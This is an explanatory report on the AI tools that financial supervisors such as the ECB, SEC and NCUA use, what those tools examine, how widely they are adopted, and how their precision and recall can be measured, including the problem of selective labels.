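# How reliable are the AI tools that financial supervisors use to oversee firms' AI?

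## What financial supervisors do and where AI enters

In financial supervision, public authorities continually oversee banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms to check whether they are sound, follow the rules and treat their customers fairly. In this report, "supervisor" means the authority, not a member of its staff. A supervisor is often a central bank, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), and sometimes a separate body, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

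Financial firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to grant credit, detect fraud and trade, and their supervisors use it to sort through what firms send them and pick out what deserves a closer look. Firms have adopted AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, according to a count reported in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Reuters, 2026). An authority may therefore use one AI system to judge the work of another, and its judgement will be only as reliable as its own system.

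### From returns to sanctions

The common standard for bank supervision is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), which the vast majority of countries have endorsed. Insurance and securities supervisors have their own standards, but their work follows much the same stages.

Supervision starts with returns, the reports each firm must regularly submit on its capital, loans, losses, cash and so on. Staff at the authority then carry out off-site analysis. They study the returns alongside published accounts and other information, compare the firm with similar ones, and decide what to follow up. Some of them then visit the firm for an on-site inspection, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines as a means of independent verification. Inspectors check whether the reported figures are reliable and whether the firm has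 adequate controls.

When supervisors find something wrong, they turn to enforcement. Under detailed criteria published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, a supervisor should raise concerns early, put any major demand to the bank's board in writing, and check that the bank has complied. The last resort is to revoke the bank's licence. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. The European Central Bank, for instance, draws up a twelve-month examination programme for each bank that fixes the type and frequency of on-site and off-site work, according to its *How does banking supervision work?*

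No authority has the staff to examine everything, so most try to spend their time where the risk is highest. In *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank study, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) describe supervisors spending much of that time collecting, validating and cross-checking data before they can exercise judgement. They see AI taking over most of these routine tasks and, more importantly, helping to identify high-risk activities. The second use is more dangerous because a tool that ranks firms by risk also affects which firms get no visit, and if it wrongly ranks a firm as low-risk, the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

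The fair comparison for a tool is with what overstretched staff would have caught without it, not with perfection. The Core Principles state that banking supervision "cannot, and should not, provide an assurance that banks will not fail".

### Soundness, conduct and markets

Prudential supervision checks whether a firm can absorb losses and pay what it owes. Conduct supervision examines how the firm treats its customers. Market supervision checks whether trading is honest, including by looking for insider dealing and price manipulation. Some countries give all three jobs to one authority. Others follow the "twin peaks" model, in which one authority handles prudential supervision and another handles both consumer protection and market integrity. *Evolution of financial regulatory regime in the United Kingdom* (2023), a briefing by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, gives Australia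 as an example of this model.

The difference matters for AI because each kind of supervision relies on different evidence. An authority can work out a banking group's capital from its accounts. *Conduct* (2016), a Toronto Centre training note for supervisors, points out that an authority has to look for misconduct in branches and sales channels. The abuses in that note range from aggressive selling and unsuitable advice to trading ahead of a customer's order. A tool for soundness works mainly on regulatory returns, a tool for market supervision on records of orders and trades, and a tool for conduct on complaints, advertisements and sales files, so good results on one kind of data are weak evidence that a tool will work on another.

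### A lender that refuses the wrong people

An invented case shows why a firm's AI concerns its supervisor. A lender receives 100,000 applications for small loans a year. Its model estimates from each application how likely the borrower is to repay, and the lender automatically refuses anyone below a cut-off. It refuses 80% of the 2,000 applicants who have recently moved to the country, compared with 30% of everyone else.

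If the recent arrivals would repay as reliably as the other applicants, a correct model would refuse 30% of them too, or 600 people. This one refuses 1,600, so 1,000 people a year are wrongly denied a loan. This happens because the lender trained the model on past loans, few of which went to recent arrivals, and the model treats a short domestic credit record as a sign of risk. Yet the lender's overall refusal rate is 31%, only one percentage point higher than it should be. Its loan book also looks healthy, because the repayment figures don't include people who were refused.

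This is first of all a conduct problem. The effect on the lender's soundness is some lost business and perhaps a legal claim. It could become a wider problem if many lenders bought the same model, because they would all refuse the same people. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks along similar lines and argues that they are largely the ones authorities have always worried about. AI makes some of them worse, especially when nobody can explain a model well enough to assess whether it is appropriate. The EU's AI Act classes the use of AI in credit underwriting (deciding whom to lend to, and on what terms) as high-risk.

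The set-up is realistic. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) collected accounts from 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Staff generally made the decision with the model's support, but some small retail loans went through automatically. Banks meant different things by a "human in the loop", and in some cases a person only explained the decision to customers who asked. For credit scoring, the banks relied on established machine-learning techniques, as the invented lender does, and none used generative AI. The banks reported all this themselves, and the ECB did not assess it.

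### What firms must do about their own models

The lender is supposed to check such a model first. Model risk management means listing, testing, independently validating and monitoring models so that decisions do not rely on a faulty one. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued jointly in April. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, so a simple spreadsheet sum does not count.

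The guidance describes three parts of validation. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as customers, products and markets change. All three rely on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is criticism from people who have the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to be objective about it, and the standing to get it fixed.

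In the lending case, outcomes analysis could easily show no problem, because it would compare predicted with actual repayment only for people who got a loan. The review of conceptual soundness is more likely to reveal one, provided that someone asks why a short credit record counts so heavily and how many recent arrivals the training data contained.

Authorities differ in how firmly they insist on any of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) sets out five principles for UK banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital: identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model falls short. The principles also cover AI and models from outside vendors. The American guidance is looser. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30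 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standard, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover the lender's scoring model but not a chatbot built on generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced an upcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

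### How supervisory tools work

Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is the software and data tools that supervisors use for oversight. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, distinguishes it from regtech, the technology that firms use to meet regulatory requirements. A bank's software for screening its customers' payments for money laundering is regtech, while an authority's system for comparing payment data from forty banks is suptech, even if the mathematics is identical. A vendor's accuracy figure from one setting does not apply to the other, because the bank has detailed data on only its own customers, while the authority has less detailed data on many firms.

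In this report, a supervisory tool is any AI system that a supervisor uses to find, rank, summarise or assess matters at the firms it oversees. A flag is a case that the tool marks for human attention. Most tools work in one of three ways.

Anomaly detection software identifies which values normally go together in data on many firms or transactions, scores each new case by how far it departs from that pattern, and flags cases that score above a threshold. For example, if loan arrears rise at every regional bank but one, that bank gets a high score. In *RegTech and SupTech in Central Banks 2026* (2026), a publication from the software vendor Regnology, a central bank official describes work on models that would find unusual patterns in firms' data in this way. The method is convenient because it needs no examples of past wrongdoing. But an unusual figure may have an innocent explanation, and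 a bad practice that every firm shares will look normal.

A trained classifier learns from past cases that people have labeled. An authority might take ten years of inspection files, label each firm by whether inspectors found a serious breach, and have the software find the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The classifier then scores every current firm on how closely it resembles the firms with breaches. This can be much better targeted than anomaly detection, but it is limited by what inspectors examined. If they never looked into a certain kind of misconduct, the firms that committed it are labeled "no breach", and the classifier learns to give similar firms low scores.

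The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. An LLM is a kind of foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many applications run on and that is usually bought from an outside provider. Developers commonly use retrieval-augmented generation to let an LLM answer questions about a set of documents. The software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage, as well as the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the LLM together with the question. The LLM writes an answer from those passages, ideally with references. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the LLM may write something that the passages do not support. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, found authorities building chatbots of this type to search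 their own rulebooks, alongside simpler tools that summarise or translate documents and more ambitious ones that check firms' submissions against the rules.

In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) ran such a check. They gave a commercial LLM the capital rules and the prospectus of a bond that a bank wanted to count towards its capital, and asked for every point where the wording of the two diverged. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, they ran each comparison five times and ranked the divergences by how often they came up. Across ten large European banks, 79 divergences appeared in at least four of the five runs. Legal and supervisory experts would still have to decide which ones matter.

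Perez-Cruz and colleagues write that before relying on the method, an authority would need to know how often experts judge the highly ranked items to be material, and how often a material difference is missing from the list. Both questions apply to every tool that flags cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. Low precision wastes inspectors' time, while low recall is harder to notice because nobody follows up on cases the tool didn't flag.

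### What the tools look at

What a tool can reveal about a firm's AI depends more on what the supervisor uses it to examine than on how it works. Three types of tool therefore need separate names, based on what they examine.

Outcome-monitoring tools watch the results of a firm's activity, such as its returns, trades, complaints and refusals, whether or not AI produced them. One might compare refusal rates across lenders. The invented lender, at 31%, would hardly stand out from a competitor at 30%. If the returns split the figures by how long applicants had lived in the country, a gap of 80% against 30% would be easy to see. Even then, the tool would show only that something was wrong. The cause could be the model, a written lending policy or a prejudiced manager.

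Model-testing tools examine the firm's model directly. For the lender, a supervisor could submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the length of the domestic credit record, and see how often the answer changed. This would identify the fault itself, but it requires access to the model. Supervisors' staff already examine some models. Banco de España's *How supervision is carried out* lists model investigations and ordinary inspections as separate forms of on-site work. This is different from automated testing by the authority, and programmes that sound like automated testing may not involve it. Under the FCA's AI Live Testing, firms deploy AI in live markets while working with the authority's technical staff, but the FCA "does not test the AI system on the firm's behalf", according to *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article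 on the OECD's AI policy site. The FCA reviews the firm's own tests and points out gaps.

AI-document tools read what a firm has written about its AI and the controls around it, such as its list of models, validation reports and risk committee minutes. An LLM could compare the lender's validation report with the supervisor's principles and flag that the validators had tested the model only on people who received loans. This would be valuable, but it depends on the firm reporting candidly, because the tool cannot detect a fault that nobody wrote down.

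The LLM tools that Prenio describes in most detail read other material, such as board minutes, banks' recovery plans and auditors' reports on payment companies, and the tool in the BIS experiment read bond prospectuses. These documents are about the firm in general, so results from such tools belong with outcome monitoring. The results show how well an LLM can read a bank's paperwork, but not whether it would notice flaws in the lender's model.

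## Which AI tools supervisors have put to use

The usual case for supervisory AI tools is that firms' AI makes more decisions and generates more paperwork than any authority's staff could review, so only AI can keep up. That conclusion holds only if firms rely on AI, people cannot check everything it does, checking part of it is not enough, and an AI tool would check the rest well enough to be worth having.

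AI use appears to be widespread among large banks in the euro area. Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, reports in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that more than 85% of large banks use AI in some form, based on data the ECB collects every year. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten significant banks were using generative AI by October. These figures don't show how much banks use AI to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, because a bank is counted even if only its programmers use a coding assistant. Machado names IT operations, legal and document work, and customer-facing tasks as the three main areas where banks are now deploying AI.

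It is widely accepted that supervisors' staff cannot check everything. The ECB argued in 2025 that supervisors must use technology to manage growing volumes of data and the new risks from banks' AI. Vero (2024), in *The use of AI technology for banking supervision*, listed fixed resources among the pressures behind the ECB's own tools. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance wrote in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that searching all this material by hand "verges on impossible" as volumes grow. But much the same was true before AI, and inspectors have always checked only a selection.

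The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises, and officials tend to put it in more cautious terms than the slogan. In *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech in Lisbon, Machado (2025) said only that AI would let the ECB's capabilities "stand a chance of keeping pace". Rathi (2026), the chief executive of the UK's FCA, says in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation. The response described there is to put more emphasis on competition, collaboration and awareness of system-wide risk, which is different from buying AI tools.

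### What a sample of 1,000 decisions can reveal

Suppose a bank's model makes ten million decisions a year about whether to block a card payment. An inspector draws 1,000 of them at random and checks whether the model got each one right. If a share p of the sample is wrong, the 95% margin of error on the model's error rate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1,000). The margin is widest, at 3.1 percentage points, when half the sampled decisions are wrong, and falls to about 0.6 points when 1% are wrong.

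A sample of 1,000 decisions gives almost the same margin of error whether the model made 100,000 decisions or ten million. Reviewing the sample at 15 minutes per decision takes 250 hours, or less than two months for one inspector. So a rising number of decisions is not a reason to use AI to estimate how often the model is wrong on average.

The argument from volume is strong, however, for rare faults, because a random sample can easily miss them. If the model wrongly blocks one payment in 10,000 because of some odd combination of currency and merchant, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of containing even one such payment. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 decisions, which would take some 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Meanwhile, the fault would affect 1,000 payments a year.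 Even if the inspector found one wrongly blocked payment among the 30,000, it would probably look like a one-off mistake rather than a pattern.

The invented lender from the previous section falls somewhere in between. It wrongly refuses 1,000 of its 100,000 applicants, all of them recent arrivals. A random sample of 1,000 applications would contain about 20 recent arrivals. The lender would have refused about 16 of them and a correct model about six, a gap too large to put down to chance. An inspector who already suspected the problem could test for it better by comparing samples of 200 recent arrivals and 200 other applicants. The fault is rare across the lender's whole business but very common among recent arrivals, and the hard part is thinking to check that group. Software that compares refusal rates across every group in the data doesn't need an inspector to suspect one first, although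 it will also flag some groups that differ only by chance.

Much of this doesn't require AI. If the records show when applicants arrived, an ordinary database query can compare refusal rates across all 100,000 applications in seconds. A large volume of material justifies using AI mainly when it is text, or when nobody can say in advance what pattern to look for.

The arithmetic shows that sampling fails on rare faults, but it doesn't show that an AI tool would catch them. A tool that scans all ten million payments and misses the fault every time is no better than the sample, and it may be worse if the lack of a flag reassures staff. In the Lisbon speech, Machado worries that the real risks could stay hidden when banks draft their submissions with AI and supervisors review them with AI. Machado proposes sampling raw data, comparing banks' accounts with independent indicators, and questioning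 anything that looks too neat. So even an authority that has invested heavily in AI tools still needs sampling to check them.

### Nine documented tools

Little has been published about the tools in use. The ECB has disclosed the most, in speeches, slides and its annual report on supervision for 2025 (ECB, 2026). The best source for the United States is a May 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors interviewed officials at seven federal financial regulators and reviewed their inventories of AI uses as of December 2024. The tools they describe include some at the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which oversees credit unions. Prenio also describes tools used by authorities that answered a survey anonymously.

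| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Stage | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena (ECB) | News, supervisory assessments, bank documents | Search results, extracts, summaries | Supervisory staff | Routine use | The firm in general |
| Heimdall (ECB) | Questionnaires about proposed bank managers | Translations, highlighted passages | Staff who assess the managers | Routine use | The firm's managers |
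| Delphi (ECB) | Market indicators, news, social media | Dashboard of emerging risks at each bank | Supervisory staff | Routine use | The firm in general |
| Navi (ECB) | Ownership and funding links | Network diagrams | Supervisory staff | Routine use | Links between firms |
| Medusa (ECB) | Supervisory findings, measures and related reports | Search results, statistics, consistency checks | Inspectors and other supervisory staff | Routine use | Written findings, including some on firms' models |
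| Insider-trading detection (SEC) | Trades | Flagged trades | Experts who decide whether to investigate | In use | Trading outcomes |
| Report checking (NCUA) | Credit unions' quarterly returns | Figures outside a predicted range | Staff who query the credit union | In use | Reported figures |
| Examination search (Federal Reserve) | Documents from bank examinations | Matching passages | Examiners | In use | The firm in general |
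| Audit-report review (unnamed authority) | Auditors' compliance reports on payment companies | Summaries and a compliance grade | Staff who choose whom to examine | Developed; extent of use unclear | The firm's compliance |

None of the nine tools is a model-testing tool. Eight are outcome-monitoring tools, counting those that read general paperwork about the firm. Medusa comes closest to an AI-document tool, though it reads supervisory findings and reports rather than the firm's own documents. The table has no column for accuracy because no accuracy figures have been published for any of the nine.

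### What the ECB's tools do

The argument from volume fits Athena best, because Athena works with text. It was meant to give more than 1,000 supervisory staff access to over five million documents, according to Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Staff can use it to find and compare passages across banks, for instance to check whether colleagues have applied a standard consistently. Inspectors also get machine-readable English versions of loan files that banks keep in local languages. In 2025 the ECB added LLMs, so Athena can now summarise documents as well as search them.

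Machado says that Athena shows its sources, so staff can check a statement against the original. This helps them catch unsupported summaries, but not passages that the search missed. An inspector who can't read the original language could also miss a mistranslated clause in a loan file. The ECB has published no figures for how often missed passages or mistranslations occur. Vero noted in the slides that by 2024 the ECB had won technology awards four years running from Central Banking, a trade publication, which makes the publication a poor source of criticism of Athena.

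Heimdall deals with "fit and proper" assessments, in which supervisors decide whether someone is suitable to run a bank. The argument for using it is mainly workload. In 2025, 48.8% of the ECB's 2,549 supervisory decisions, or about 1,240, concerned such assessments. The software translates the questionnaires where necessary and highlights passages for review. Machado stresses that it does not decide anything, but a reader with a long queue may skim whatever is not highlighted. To find out how often this matters, the ECB could have staff read a random selection of questionnaires without the highlights and compare the results.

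Delphi and Navi bring together scattered information. Delphi shows market indicators alongside news and social media posts about a bank, so that staff can see trouble building in close to real time. Navi maps the ownership and funding links between groups, and the ECB has been using it to study how a shock at one institution might spread to others. Delphi is useful if its warnings come before actual trouble and false alarms aren't too frequent. Navi makes no predictions itself, so its value depends mainly on whether its data is complete, because a funding link missing from the data looks the same on the map as one that doesn't exist.

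Of these tools, Medusa comes closest to firms' models. In 2024 Vero described it as an AI application for checking the consistency of assessment reports on internal models, which banks use, with the supervisor's permission, to calculate their own capital requirements. A year later Machado described a broader tool for everyone who works on supervisory findings and the measures that follow from them. The ECB apparently wants to go further. *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a September report from the Greek news site iefimerida.gr, describes a move to using AI to compare findings and measures across the whole system.

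Suppose inspectors find the same weakness in two banks' models but give one bank a deadline and the other only a recommendation. Nobody who worked on just one of the cases would notice the difference, but a search across all findings could bring up both. However, Medusa compares only what people wrote about the models, so it would miss a fault that the inspectors at both banks overlooked.

In October 2025 Machado said that staff would soon be able to query the ECB's supervisory data in plain English. By March 2026 the ECB listed assistants for data queries and document reviews as available.

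### What American regulators use

The American tools in GAO's audit are older in design, and most of them work on numbers. The NCUA's tool, for example, predicts a range for each item in a credit union's quarterly report and flags any item that falls outside it. If a credit union has had about $2 million of overdue loans for several quarters and suddenly reports $20 million, staff will ask it to check the figure, which may have an extra zero. The tool would miss a figure that has been wrong by the same amount for years, because its prediction would be wrong too. It is useful for catching reporting errors and sudden changes, but it should not be expected to find a steady bias in a lending model.

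The NCUA also uses AI in stress tests, which estimate how larger credit unions would fare under various economic conditions. Examiners weigh any predicted capital shortfall against other information before deciding whether to act.

At the SEC, staff use AI to look for possible insider trading, and experts then review the flagged trades to decide which to investigate. The argument for using AI to handle large volumes of data is close to its strongest here, since insider trades are rare and a random sample of trades would contain almost none. Precision and recall also matter most here. GAO gives no figures for either, and nobody outside the SEC can tell whether most flags lead to an investigation.

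The Federal Reserve's tool has the more modest job of searching examination documents. A single bank usually has from 100 to over 1,000 of them, some more than 100 pages long, and examiners used to go through them by hand. Officials told GAO that the tool had made examiners more productive. That is believable, but saving time doesn't show what examiners now find or miss.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had the plan most relevant to the invented lender. It intended to use AI to extract data from credit reports, to help examiners gather what they need to judge whether a bank complies with fair-lending laws. This would still be outcome monitoring and would not test the bank's model.

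All the regulators that used AI told GAO that they combined its output with other information and never let it make a decision alone. None yet used generative AI for supervision, although the OCC intended to and the Federal Reserve was exploring it. Some of this is surely out of date two years later. In 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, used AI to look for errors and outliers in firms' data and had scored 27 further ideas for feasibility and value. Its chairman has since said the agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. In December, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

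Britain's FCA was considering AI-assisted case reviews in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). AI agents would help staff go through cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgements. This plan describes what the FCA hopes for and is not yet evidence of how well the agents work.

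### Tools without a name attached

Some of the more ambitious uses come from authorities that Prenio does not identify. One of them receives long annual compliance reports on payment companies from the companies' auditors. The reports have no consistent format, and some arrive as scanned pages or slides. The authority's application turns the images into text, then an LLM summarises the text by topic and grades how far the company complies with the rules. Staff view the results on a dashboard and use them to choose which companies to examine next and which should face enforcement.

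Accuracy figures would be especially useful here, because the tool influences who gets a visit, and a poor-quality scan alone could produce a wrong "compliant" grade.

Another authority is developing an application for recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances under severe stress. The software checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them, gives a reason for each result and flags what needs closer review. It uses a standard template that the authority's staff already work with, so they can fill in the template by hand and compare results, which makes the application easier to test than most. A third authority is working on an application for board minutes that would estimate how far each director dominates the discussion and how much reputational risk the bank faces. Correct answers are much harder to define for this application,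 partly because minutes are edited summaries and may leave out much of what a director said.

In most authorities that already had generative AI applications, staff could choose whether to use them. Only one authority had an application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

### How close anyone has come to testing a firm's model

The closest example of a direct challenge to banks' own estimates is an ECB model that may not have used AI. It was what supervisors call a challenger model, built to produce a separate estimate of the banks' losses on loans to heavily indebted companies. Together with a detailed review of potential losses, it initially pointed to a €13 billion shortfall in the money that banks had set aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Curbs Black Box Models to End Standoff Over Risky Loans* (2025). The banks objected fiercely. The ECB cut the figure to around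 €7 billion, then lowered it again and scaled back its use of the model.

When a supervisor's model, of whatever kind, disagrees with a bank's figures, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The cut in this episode may mean that the first estimate was far too high, that the banks were good at pushing back, or both. A challenger model also doesn't show how the bank's own model works. The BIS's Project Noor, which concerns the explainability of AI models, addresses that more directly, but it is a project, not a tool in routine supervisory use.

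Supervisors may also lack the legal power to examine AI providers. Credit unions mostly don't have the resources to build AI systems, so they rely on outside providers for loan decisions and other tasks. Unlike the bank regulators, the NCUA has no authority to examine those providers' services, and GAO has asked Congress since 2015 to consider granting it. If the NCUA uses AI to flag an odd number in a credit union's report, it would still be unable to examine the company whose model produced the lending decisions behind that number.

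### What authorities publish instead of accuracy

Authorities mostly report how many people use a tool and how much time it saves. Vero's slides chart rising numbers of users and queries. The ECB's November *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) describes digital tools as a way to make supervision more efficient, effective and risk-based. Machado says the main gain has been quality, because staff can draw on a wider range of sources. That may well be right, but it is an institution's judgement of its own tools, with no comparison against what staff found before.

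In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators said they found it difficult to measure the value of AI, so many of them probably don't have good figures to publish. Some respondents to Prenio's survey named more accurate information as a benefit of generative AI, but inaccurate information was one of the two most cited challenges, along with getting staff to accept the tools. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about errors while a tool is only an optional reference. If so, their current comfort with these tools is a poor guide to how the tools would perform as a fixed part of the process.

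### How many supervisors use AI

Surveys give very different impressions of how far all this has spread, mainly because they count different things.

The Cambridge Centre asked 130 authorities to rate their own adoption of AI. Two chose "transforming" and 23 chose "scaling", which together put a fifth of authorities at an advanced stage, compared with 40% of financial firms. Another 43 authorities were running pilots, and the remaining 62 were still exploring AI or hardly using it. A third of authorities in advanced economies had reached an advanced stage, compared with a tenth in emerging and developing economies. However, 36% of authorities in emerging and developing economies thought AI could transform their work by 2030, against 17% in advanced economies. The Cambridge Centre suggests that authorities with few staff may see AI as a way to make up for the shortage.

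Among specific supervisory tasks, AI is most commonly used to detect market misconduct. Of the 74 authorities for which this task was relevant, 23 (31%) were using AI for it, 16 in pilots and seven in full use. AI was in full use at eight of 78 authorities for supervising firms' defences against money laundering, seven of 105 for conduct and consumer protection, and five of 108 for inspections and similar supervisory processes. Full deployment for these core tasks therefore ranges from about one authority in twenty to one in ten.

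Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) seems to contradict this. Of 35 institutions, 25.7% reported no AI use, so about three quarters used some, up from 24.2% a year earlier. A single institution moves the result by almost three percentage points, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two results probably differ because Central Banking counts any use of AI. The most common use was summarising, and an authority whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts as a user in Central Banking's figures but might well be "exploring" in Cambridge's.

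A World Bank contribution to the Cambridge report found that by mid-2025, staff at authorities in emerging and developing economies had widely adopted basic generative AI for drafting and summarising. Only a limited number of these authorities appeared to use AI for core supervisory tasks, and those were at an early stage or still running tests.

In Prenio's survey from early 2025, 32 of 42 authorities (76%) were experimenting with generative AI, developing it or using it in supervision. Only 12 (29%) were using it. Someone could honestly report either figure as the share of supervisors "working with" generative AI, so that wording can easily mislead.

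Far fewer authorities fully use AI tools to help choose which trades or firms get a closer look than to summarise documents. The low figures for selection tools matter more for judging reliability, because a poor summary can waste time or mislead, but readers can usually check it against the original document.

### What supervisors know about firms' AI

An authority needs to know where firms use AI models before it can examine them, but most authorities don't collect that information. In the Cambridge survey, 24% of authorities collected data on firms' adoption of AI, while 43% didn't and had no plans to start within two years. Only 16% collected data on model risk, data quality and governance. The ECB is better placed than most because it collects data from large banks every year. In the United States, an FDIC working group had developed strategies for collecting data on how banks use AI,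 according to GAO.

The gap is widest for bias, the kind of fault the invented lender has. Half of the authorities ranked algorithmic bias among the five biggest risks of AI in finance, but only six out of 114 collected any data on discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias, and 59% had no plans to. Of the firms that answered, 65% said they did not monitor their models for bias. At a lender like the invented one, quite possibly nobody records refusals by how long applicants have lived in the country, and without those figures no supervisory tool can detect a difference in refusal rates.

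## How to tell whether a supervisory tool is accurate

An authority with the right data still has to find out how often its tool is right. It needs more than one number, because the tool can flag a firm that has done nothing wrong or miss one that has done something wrong. The evidence on measuring these mistakes comes mostly from payment records, tax returns and bond documents. None of it comes from a tool that examines a firm's model, although the same methods would work there.

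### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Every case that a tool screens falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are real breaches that the tool flags, and false positives (FP) are innocent cases that it flags. False negatives (FN) are real breaches that it misses, and true negatives (TN) are innocent cases that it leaves alone. The main measures are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
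- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A tool with a low false-positive rate often doesn't have high precision. Suppose a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate screens 100,000 cases, of which 0.5% are real breaches. It would correctly flag 450 breaches and wrongly flag 4,975 other cases, so its precision would be about 8%.

| | Real breach | No breach | Total |
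|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The tool catches 450 of the 500 breaches and misses 50. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 cases without a breach, producing 4,975 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 450/5,425, or about 8%, so staff who follow up every flag will find nothing wrong in about eleven cases out of twelve. At two hours per flag, the follow-up would take one person about six years.

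This tool sorts 94,975 of the 100,000 cases correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate by the same measure.

Precision is so low here because only 0.5% of all cases are real breaches, a share known as the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f). The same tool would have a precision of 49% if the base rate were 5%, and 95% if its developer tested it on equal numbers of breaches and innocent cases. A supervisor given a precision figure should therefore ask how common breaches were in the test data.

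A precision of 8% isn't necessarily bad. Staff who picked cases at random would find one breach in every 200, while staff who follow the flags find one in 12. Staff could also raise the score at which the tool flags a case, which would usually mean fewer false alarms but more misses. It is therefore hard to compare two tools unless both flag the same number of cases.

### Why misses are hard to count

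A supervisor can measure precision by following up the tool's flags and counting how many were right. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many breaches the tool missed, and supervisors investigate mainly what the tool flagged.

Suppose staff investigate every flag but learn of only one in ten of the breaches the tool misses, perhaps from a whistleblower. The tool in the example would then have caught 450 of the 455 known breaches, an apparent recall of 99%. A tool that caught only half of the 500 breaches would still have an apparent recall of 91%, or 250 of 275 known breaches.

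Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which whether anyone learns the true answer depends on an earlier decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, connects it to a problem that medical statisticians described in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be very inaccurate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and credit repayment among the fields with the same problem.

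A supervisor's classifier learns only from firms that inspectors chose to visit, just as the invented lender's model learned only from people who received loans. The classifier then influences which firms inspectors visit next, and those visits produce more training data. If inspectors rarely visited small brokers in the past, the classifier will have few examples of breaches at these firms, so it will flag few of them for inspection and get few new examples.

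De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard statistical corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail here, even when the data contain everything that influenced the earlier decisions. A correction can give more weight to the few small brokers that inspectors visited, but it has no data to weight if they visited none.

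Money laundering is an extreme case. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) points out that most laundering goes undetected, so many criminal transactions are labeled as innocent in real data. A tool trained on such data learns not to flag similar transactions. Its measured precision is also doubtful, because some apparent false alarms may be laundering that nobody confirmed.

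The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a tax agency, not a financial supervisor, but it faces the same difficulty, and outsiders have examined its methods. GAO found that the main performance measure for one IRS audit-selection program was the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. An agency can lower this rate, which equals one minus precision, by auditing only the most obvious cases, but it may then miss more cheats.

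### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate recall is to pick some unflagged cases at random and investigate them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. This can take a lot of work. In the example, about one in 1,900 unflagged cases is a breach (50 of 94,575), so a random sample of 1,000 has a 59% chance of containing none.

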